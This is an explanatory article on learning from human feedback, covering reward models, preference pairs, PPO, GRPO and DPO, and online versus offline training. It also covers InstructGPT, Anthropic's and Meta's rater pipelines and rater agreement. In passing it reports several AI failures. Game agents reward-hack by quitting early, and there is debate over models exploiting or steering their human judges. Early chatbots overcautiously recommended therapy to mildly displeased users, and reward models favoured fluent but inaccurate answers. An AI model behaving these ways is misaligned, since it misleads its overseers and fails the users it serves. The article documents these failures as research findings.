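# Learning from human feedback in language models, recommender systems and self-driving cars

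## Reward models, preference pairs, and online and offline learning

Learning from human feedback uses people's judgements or reactions to decide which outputs to encourage when training an AI system. Developers use versions of it for chatbots, for the recommender systems that choose what appears in a video or social-media feed, and for self-driving cars. Some feedback is explicit, meaning that a person gives a judgement on purpose, as when a paid rater marks one of two chatbot answers as better or a viewer answers a survey question. Other feedback is implicit, meaning that the developer treats a person's behaviour as a judgement, as when a viewer clicks on a video or scrolls past it, a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, or a driver grabs the wheel.

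The method grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. In 2009, a system called TAMER learned from people who scored an agent's actions in real time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games by asking people to choose between short clips of play. OpenAI applied the idea to language models, and when it announced ChatGPT, it named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the training method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this history in more detail and sets out most of the mathematics below.

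### Policies, rewards and imitation

A policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is a whole answer. A recommender picks an item to show based on the user and their history, and a self-driving car picks a path based on the street scene. A reward is a number that rates how good the action was, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

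Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random. After many rounds of trial and error, it becomes a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off above".

The thermostat's choices affect its later ones, since a heater left on now makes the room warmer in ten minutes. The same is true of driving, and of a feed that shapes what a user comes back for. In such problems the policy has to maximise a sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Standard chatbot training leaves this out. Each episode is one prompt and one complete answer, the answer gets a single reward, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote.

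Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human behaviour, such as a good writer's answers or a driver's steering and braking, without using a reward. Chatbots usually first learn to answer questions this way. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several problems with relying on demonstrations. Someone has to be able to give good demonstrations, the learner struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a driver who tailgates may not want to ride in a self-driving car that tailgates.

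A reward is useful if somebody can write it down. A thermostat's reward takes one line, but for a poem it is hard to know where to begin. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both and asked the reader which was better. Most readers will have an opinion, but none of them could turn it into a formula that also works for the next poem. By contrast, a program can check the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" Kaufmann and colleagues raise the same difficulty of writing down a reward for household robots and for cars in busy city traffic.

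A reward formula that looks right can be worse than none, because the system being trained will exploit its gaps. The survey cites game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative points. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but the system does not do what people wanted. Human judgement lets developers skip the formula, because people can often recognise a good output that they could neither specify nor produce. It does not eliminate reward hacking, though. Kaufmann and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether a system trained this way may learn to exploit its judges' mistakes, or to steer them towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

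### From comparisons to a reward model

People cannot judge every output from a training run, so developers train a second model to predict human judgements. This model usually learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparing outputs is generally easier than rating them, and that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency, since each output is judged against the other. However, a single comparison carries little information. A reward model trained on comparisons can also learn to reward a feature that merely happened to accompany the better outputs. Two answers to the same prompt are easy to compare, but recorded drives are harder because two of them seldom begin from the same scene.

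To get from "A is better than B" to numbers, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score *r*, and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of those scores. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wide gap between scores gives a probability close to 0% or 100%.

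The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number. Training shows it a pair, takes its two scores and computes a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. With *r*<sub>c</sub> for the score of the answer that the person chose and *r*<sub>r</sub> for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

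Suppose that the model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the scores were swapped, the model would give the person's choice only a 31% chance, and the loss would be 1.17. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which here means raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score answers that nobody has judged.

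The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same 69% and the same loss, so a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between sources of disagreement. A predicted 69% might describe one person who wavers, or a population in which 69% of people like long answers and 31% strongly dislike them. The reward model gives the same two scores in both cases. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right, but it always reduces human preferences to a single scale.

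### Training a policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. Doing only that tends to go wrong. The reward model is a stand-in for people, reliable near the kind of answers that they judged and unreliable far away from them, and an unrestrained policy will wander off to wherever the scores are highest. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with:

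$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, π the policy in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over answers is from the reference model's. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each answer the policy writes by that answer's probability under the reference model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over many answers. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily relative to the reward.

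Suppose an answer has a reward of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 2, meaning that the policy is now about 7.4 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the answer contributes 1.0. With β at 1, the penalty is 2 and the answer contributes −0.8, so the policy would do better to stay closer to the starting model.

Most of this training for language models uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward to expect. PPO makes tokens more likely when the result is better than predicted and less likely when it is worse. The "proximal" part limits these changes. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability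 under the slightly older policy that wrote the batch, which is a form of importance weighting. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, the token produces no further update. According to Lambert, PPO commonly takes one to four update steps per batch before the policy writes new answers.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, removes the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.4. The first answer is 0.8 above average and becomes more likely, the second is exactly average and is not adjusted, and the other two become less likely. The original version also divides each difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. This step is disputed because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly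 all the answers did equally well or equally badly. GRPO saves the memory a value model would use, but needs more answers per prompt.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Both algorithms need a reward model running alongside the policy and a steady supply of new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs neither. It is derived algebraically from the penalised objective above.

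For any given reward, that objective has an exact solution. Written out for a single answer, the quantity to maximise is the reward minus β times the log-ratio. Rearranged, the whole expression becomes a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution:

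$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: start with the reference model and multiply each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. *Z*(*x*) rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But turning the equation round gives the reward in terms of the policy. Write ℓ(*y*) for an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. For the best policy, then,

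$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which only looks at the gap between two rewards. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and a preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_c)-\beta\,\ell(y_r)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score, so the policy also acts as the reward model.

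At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer −1. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about a third as likely to produce the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the gap is 0.3, the predicted preference is σ(0.3), or 57%, and the loss is 0.55. The predicted preference is still close to 50% because β is small. To reach the 69% of the earlier example, the two log-ratios would have to be 8 apart instead of 3.

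One weakness of this loss is that log-ratios of −1 and −4, which are also 3 apart, give the same value even though the policy has become less likely to write the preferred answer. Lambert describes this happening in DPO training, where both answers lose probability, the rejected one loses more, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset that nobody compared. PPO and GRPO would at least sample some of those answers and score them.

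### What "online" can mean

That contrast is why PPO is usually called online and DPO offline. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, classes DPO as offline reinforcement learning because its data are collected beforehand and never change. It classes PPO as online because PPO explores, with the reward model as a proxy for the outside world. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction based on whether the samples come from the current policy or a fixed one.

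Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that "online" and "offline" describe the training set-up rather than the algorithm. If something can judge new answers during training, DPO can learn from those answers too, and it is then online. They are right, but their definition counts feedback from a person and feedback from a reward model alike, and having a person available during training is very different from having a reward model available. This ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion when chatbots, feeds and cars are discussed together.

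In most papers on language models, "online" means that the policy keeps writing new answers and a fixed reward model scores them, without a person looking at any of them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared degrees of online training in this sense. Their system at Meta kept two copies of a model, one to write answers and one to train, and copied the trained weights to the first every *s* steps. With *s* at 1, the training is fully online. With *s* at infinity, all answers come from the starting model and the training is offline. They also tried values of 5, 10 and 100. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst of each batch became a DPO pair. The prompts were ones that people had typed into ChatGPT, but the training did not use those people's opinions of the new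 answers.

In a more demanding sense, online learning requires fresh human labels, meaning that people judge the policy's current output while the policy is still changing. Kaufmann and colleagues use this sense when they describe RLHF as interactive and online. Their generic algorithm alternates between asking people about the policy's recent behaviour, updating the reward model with their answers, and training the policy further. This keeps the reward model up to date with the kind of output the policy now produces. It also requires people to be available throughout training, though training can continue while their answers are pending.

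A deployed policy can also learn from live users or roads, changing in response to what happens there. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) lists online advertising and autonomous systems among the areas where gathering data can be expensive, slow or high-stakes. A poor choice tried in live use affects someone, whereas a poor answer sampled in a data centre only wastes a little computing time.

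A system can be online in one of these senses and offline in the others. For example, PPO run against a reward model built from last year's comparisons trains on new outputs, but it relies on old labels and involves no live users. Training in repeated rounds falls between online and offline learning. Developers collect a batch of feedback on the current model, train on it, release or sample from the new model, and start again.

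| What is fresh | Online learning | Repeated rounds | Offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, scored by a fixed reward model | The policy writes new answers at every training step or nearly so | The policy writes a new set of answers after each full pass of training | All the answers existed before training began |
| Human labels | People judge outputs while the policy is changing | People judge a batch from each finished version | All the judgements existed before training began |
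| Live use | The deployed policy changes as users or drivers react to it | Reactions to one release help to train the next | Training uses only a log of what an earlier policy did |

When training runs in repeated rounds, each round is offline learning. The model trains on a fixed record that an earlier version of it, the logging policy, produced. Between rounds, a new record replaces the old one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this should help with preference pairs, because even a modest first batch moves the policy towards better answers, so the next batch compares answers more like those worth telling apart. How much is lost without fresh data has to be measured.

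"On-policy" is often confused with "online", but *BPO* (2024) distinguishes them. Training is online if new samples from intermediate versions of the policy keep entering the data, and on-policy only if every sample comes from the version that is learning from it. Lambert points out that people who work on preference tuning also call data on-policy if it came from the model's own checkpoint before tuning began. Under the stricter definition, that data stops being on-policy after the first update.

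### Narrow and broad uses of "RLHF"

The term RLHF also varies in scope. In the narrow sense, it means training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and then improving the language model by reinforcement learning against that reward model. This definition excludes DPO, which has no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning step, although many people call DPO a form of RLHF. It also excludes training on mathematics or code in which a program checks the answer. That is reinforcement learning, and developers increasingly use it to build language models, but the reward does not come from a person's judgement of the output.

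In its broad sense, RLHF covers any method in which signals from people define the system's objective. Kaufmann and colleagues define the term this way, and the signals they list include comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections, advice, natural-language comments and implicit feedback. In most of their survey, however, they use the narrower sense and cover only methods that learn a reward model.

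Clicks fall under the broad use only. They are implicit feedback, since a person who clicks on a video isn't comparing it with another to train a reward model. A recommender may well contain a model that predicts clicks and serves as a kind of reward, but that model learned from behaviour rather than deliberate comparisons.

Takeovers, in which a human driver ends or overrides automated driving, also belong to the broad use, but their exact place in it depends on what the developer does with them. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish an emergency stop, which shows only that something was wrong, from an intervention, in which the person takes control and does something else instead. They would use the stop only as a supplement to other feedback because it carries so little information. After an intervention, training can treat the moment of takeover as a penalty on whatever the policy was doing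 just before, which provides a reward. It can also treat what the driver did next as an example to copy, which is imitation learning, with the feedback used only to select the moments to learn from.

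## How chatbots are trained on paid comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented example of RLHF in the narrow sense. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step from choosing the prompts to running the final tests. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict the next token of internet text. If a user typed an instruction, GPT-3 might add more instructions of the same kind instead of following it.

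### What the rater sees

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified them that it might train future models on what they typed. Paid raters wrote the prompts for the first model, which had no such customers. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. Over 96% of the data was in English. Nearly half of the customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and about one in eight was an open question.

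To illustrate these prompts, the researchers made up a request for a short story about a bear that goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and goes home. For each prompt, OpenAI sampled between four and nine answers, mostly from a model that had already learned to imitate answers written by raters. A rater scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction. The rater then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties for answers of similar quality.

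About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI chose them with a test that included ranking answers, and looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers. Of the 19 who replied to a later survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests because OpenAI cared most about those.

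Other developers had raters write the prompts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked raters to chat with a model about anything they liked. At each turn the rater saw two answers and chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from that answer. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected raters for the quality of their conversations, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well.

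Meta used a similar procedure for *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two different versions of the model, which made the pairs more varied. They also marked how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

### From the ranking to the finished model

A ranking of five bear stories without ties contains ten preference pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together. The reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the quirks of its training examples and did worse on new ones. Each of the five stories appears in four of the ten pairs, so the reward model was trained on the same text repeatedly. The researchers fixed this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into a single training step. This also took less computing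 time, because the reward model could score each story once and use that score in every pair containing the story.

The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. To check that the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular people, the researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating which group was left out. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This was about as well as one rater could predict another's choice, since raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

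OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts, using the reward model rather than people to judge its answers. This training made the policy worse on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on internet text.

For the final tests, raters compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, the figure was 71%. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3.

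The comparisons contributed less than the 85% suggests, because InstructGPT had also learned from answers that raters wrote. It won about 73% of the time against a model of the same size trained only on those written answers, which is still a large effect. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

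### Repeated rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Most of OpenAI's comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet gone through PPO. But a policy soon writes better answers than any the raters have compared, and the reward model must still score them. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They thought this was because they had too little data on high-scoring answers, so they had raters compare answers from each new policy.

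Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected their first 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness using a model without RLHF. For another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons, the model typically wrote 16 answers at a time and an early reward model selected the best. The last 22,000, all for helpfulness, came from policies that had gone through RLHF. Over about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave raters the new policies to talk to. They called this "iterated online" training, although they trained a new model each time instead of continuously updating one. They also kept several versions in use at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied.

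The newer answers were harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the first set of comparisons, 70% on the second and 67% on the last.

Raters preferred the weekly models to earlier ones, but those models had also been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To rule out these explanations, Anthropic trained two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One policy used only comparisons from the first set, and the other used an even mixture of all three. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that comparing better answers helps, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates. Only a third of the mixture came from the weekly models, and another third came from answers that an early reward model had selected. The raters also changed during the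 project, and Bai and colleagues thought rater quality had probably improved.

Because raters were asked to choose the more harmful answer, the data showed the model what to avoid. But beyond the first turn of a conversation, it gave no guidance on how to handle a harmful request well. Some early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask raters for the best answer in future.

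For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, almost nine times as many as Anthropic, and trained five successive versions of the chatbot. It used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the more helpful answer is often the less safe one. The reward was the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was low, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

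Meta also made use of the raters' statements about how much better their choice was. It subtracted a margin *m* from the gap between the two scores in the reward-model loss, with a larger margin for pairs that had a clearer winner:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$$

Suppose again that the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Without a margin the loss is 0.37. If the rater called the chosen answer significantly better and the margin for such pairs is 1, the loss rises to 0.80, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

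The reward models learned very little from close pairs. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model agreed with the rater on 94% of the pairs in which the rater had marked one answer "significantly better". It agreed on 55% of the closest pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Until the fourth version, Meta improved the policy by rejection sampling alone. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. After that, Meta added PPO on top. Training in rounds made the third version, which learned only from the second's answers, struggle more than earlier versions to write rhyming poetry. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which it said dealt with the problem.

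Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 chatbot with the ChatGPT of the time on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. Llama 2 won on 36% of prompts, tied on 31.5% and lost on the rest. The two were about level, at least on these prompts, which included no coding or reasoning.

### Llama 3 and Meta's choice of DPO

A year later, Meta described a revised method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it collected new comparisons and trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far. The reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the policy to imitate those answers, along with other examples. It then trained the policy further with DPO. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, reasoning and tool use. Meta did not publish the total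 number of comparisons.

Raters could now improve the answer they chose, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. This gave some prompts three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top. The margin helped less as the dataset grew, so Meta dropped it from the reward-model loss. Meta also threw out every pair in which the chosen answer was only slightly or marginally better.

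Meta had also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on tests such as IFEval, which measures how closely a model follows instructions. Meta gave no figures for the comparison.

However, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reported that DPO performed worse when its preference pairs differed from the starting model's training data. The researchers then had their model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO in repeated rounds. The share of safe answers became comparable to PPO's 99.5%.

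These results conflict less than they seem to, because Meta ran DPO in repeated rounds rather than on one fixed dataset. It trained the reward model on all of its comparisons but used mainly the newest batches for DPO. Those batches included answers from the best recent models, so they resembled what the policy in training would write. Meta's experience therefore supports using DPO in repeated rounds, but provides little evidence about using it on an old dataset.

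Meta also modified DPO. To stop the preferred answer from losing probability along with the rejected one, it added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that encourages the policy to give the preferred answer a high probability. It also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss, because including them sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta suspected this happened because the same tokens appeared in both answers, so DPO was pushing their probability up and down at the same time.

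### What has replaced some of the raters

By the time of Llama 3, models generated most of the data for this stage of Meta's training. For programming, Llama 3 wrote a solution and a set of tests, Meta ran them, and the model used any error messages to revise its work. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Without this outside check, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own output did not help and could make it worse.

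When code could not run by itself, such as a small fragment a user wanted changed, an earlier version of Llama 3 graded the answer for correctness and style. Meta initially kept only answers with perfect grades, but the model's benchmark results fell, mainly because this removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to difficult prompts until they passed.

Developers now combine several sources of reward, and people have a different job in each:

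| Source of reward | What judges the answer | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A paid rater | Which of two bear stories is better? | Make each judgement |
| AI feedback | A language model | The same choice between two stories | Write the principles and check the model's judgements |
| Written rubric | Usually a language model, one criterion at a time | Does the bear meet a seal? Does it go home? | Write or approve the criteria |
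| Checkable reward | A program | Does the code pass its tests? | Supply problems, answers or tests |

A rubric can be combined with any kind of judge. InstructGPT's raters already had written guidelines, and a model that compares two answers may use a list of principles. Checkable rewards differ more fundamentally, because a program applies a fixed test instead of relying on a judge's opinion. They can still reward wrong answers if the test is incomplete.

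It is hard to tell how much each source contributes to the current leading chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model learned through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, and credits part of the improvement in the model's behaviour to better grading during that training. Its account of data and training does not mention human comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists material generated by earlier GPT models, some users' interactions, and data that OpenAI and its vendors created. For the last of these, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals on examples of real office work. The summary does not give the number of raters or comparisons, or mention a reward model.

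That is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped using comparisons. The data from vendors could easily include them, and OpenAI said that some of the training data for the preceding model, GPT-5.6, came from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's release tests have clearly changed, though. In 2022, raters' preferences were the main measure. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also ran it on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as for the previous model.

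Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and its card for Claude Opus 5 both list public and private datasets and synthetic data among the training material, and both have a separate section on crowd workers. The company was more specific in its May 2025 card for Claude 4, saying that crowd workers helped improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic has also used AI feedback since 2022, when it introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles.

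Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with an emphasis on checkable rewards and rewards produced by models. It does not specify how much human preference data Google used for them.

Chinese developers have published more detail about their methods. When DeepSeek trained R1 in 2025, it used rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. For general helpfulness it used a reward model trained on preference pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged. Moonshot's Kimi K2, also from 2025, learned to judge answers partly from existing preference data, then used written rubrics to compare its own answers to open-ended requests. Alibaba described three kinds of reward for Qwen3 that year: rules, a model that compares an answer with a reference answer, and, for requests without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. All three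 companies may train their newer models differently.

Alibaba's division of labour is probably a good guide to where people are still needed. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that human feedback is most useful when people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to formalise. Judging whether a story is charming or a letter of condolence strikes the right tone still fits that description, though checking whether a proof is correct no longer does. People are also needed for specialist work, but an ordinary rater may not know what a good legal memo looks like, so developers pay professionals to compare answers. These professionals may also write examples and grading criteria.

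### How often raters agree

The quality of this training depends on the people judging, and they often disagree. OpenAI's 72.6% agreement is fairly high. In a sample of 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, 63% agreement gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26.

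Raters disagree partly because some comparisons are close. When Meta's raters compared Llama 2 with other chatbots, their agreement, measured with a similar statistic, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two chatbots were evenly matched.

The format of the question also affects how much raters agree. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) discusses an earlier machine translation experiment in which raters either scored single translations on a five-point scale or chose the better of two. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for the scores and 0.39 for the choices. This goes against the usual view, which Kaufmann and colleagues report, that comparisons are more consistent.

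Kreutzer and colleagues gave two reasons. Researchers can adjust scores for raters who are generally harsh or generous, and choices become close to arbitrary when two translations are equally good or differ by only a few words. The researchers calculated both figures after cleaning the data in different ways, dropping inconsistent raters from the scores and the most disputed translations from the choices. A reward model trained on only a few hundred of the scores also significantly improved the translation system.

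The result may not carry over to chatbots, because two answers to a prompt usually differ more than two translations of a sentence do. Meta's practice of discarding near-ties also removes many of the pairs that cause trouble. Still, developers should not assume that comparisons are more reliable, especially for short answers.

More recent studies have measured agreement on labels instead of on choices between answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. Expertise helped with the easy texts, on which crowd workers agreed much less often than experts, but it did not remove the difficulty of the hard ones.

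Precise questions also seem to help raters agree. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot answers broke particular written rules. Two people agreed on 88.9% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.76, and an AI judge agreed with a person on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. Agreement was much lower on a subtler task in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), in which two experts classified how chatbots responded to users who disagreed with them. Kappa was 0.54 between the two experts and 0.52 between an AI judge and one of the experts.

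Raters can also agree more on one quality of an answer than on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far an answer soothed the user but 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user thought or did. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

In the two studies with comparable figures, the AI judge agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, so it is reasonable to replace some raters with models, particularly for applying clear rules. But people and models can both be wrong even when they agree. Bai and colleagues noticed that raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying was not helpful. A reward model trained on such choices can learn the same preference. In one test, Anthropic's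 reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections than to an admission of ignorance.

Disagreement between raters is not always an error. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies disagreement among experts rather than removing it, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can erase real differences between raters. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice may discard a view that many users share.

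Raters also have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. Whoever asked for the story about the bear and the seal might have wanted a bedtime story for a four-year-old or a parody for a friend, and the rater saw only the prompt.

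## How language models learn from users' reactions

Users know what they wanted from a prompt, and sometimes show whether they got it by pressing a thumbs-up button, complaining, or deleting code the assistant has just written. These reactions are inexpensive for developers to collect and come from the people who use the product. But most users don't react, and those who do may be responding to something other than the quality of the answer.

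### What an assistant can record

| What the user does | How it can become a reward | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs up or down, or adds a heart | A model learns to predict the reaction, and its prediction serves as the reward | Few people do it, and they may be reacting to the tone |
| Accepts or ignores suggested code | Each outcome earns a fixed number of points | The user may accept code that turns out to be wrong |
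| Keeps or deletes the code later | Code that survives earns more | Code can survive because nobody looked at it again |
| Copies an answer | Copying counts as weak approval | People also copy mistakes to show to a friend |
| Rewrites an answer | The user's version becomes the better half of a preference pair | The changes may reflect one person's taste |
| Complains or asks again | The first answer loses points, or forms a pair with a corrected one | The user may have changed their mind |

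Companies have reported training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, heart reactions and code suggestions that users accepted. It is just as easy to record when users copy text or rewrite it themselves, but no company reports training on these actions in the accounts discussed below.

Few users react to a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on about one message in 1,000. The users who gave hearts were also not typical, as the hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI.

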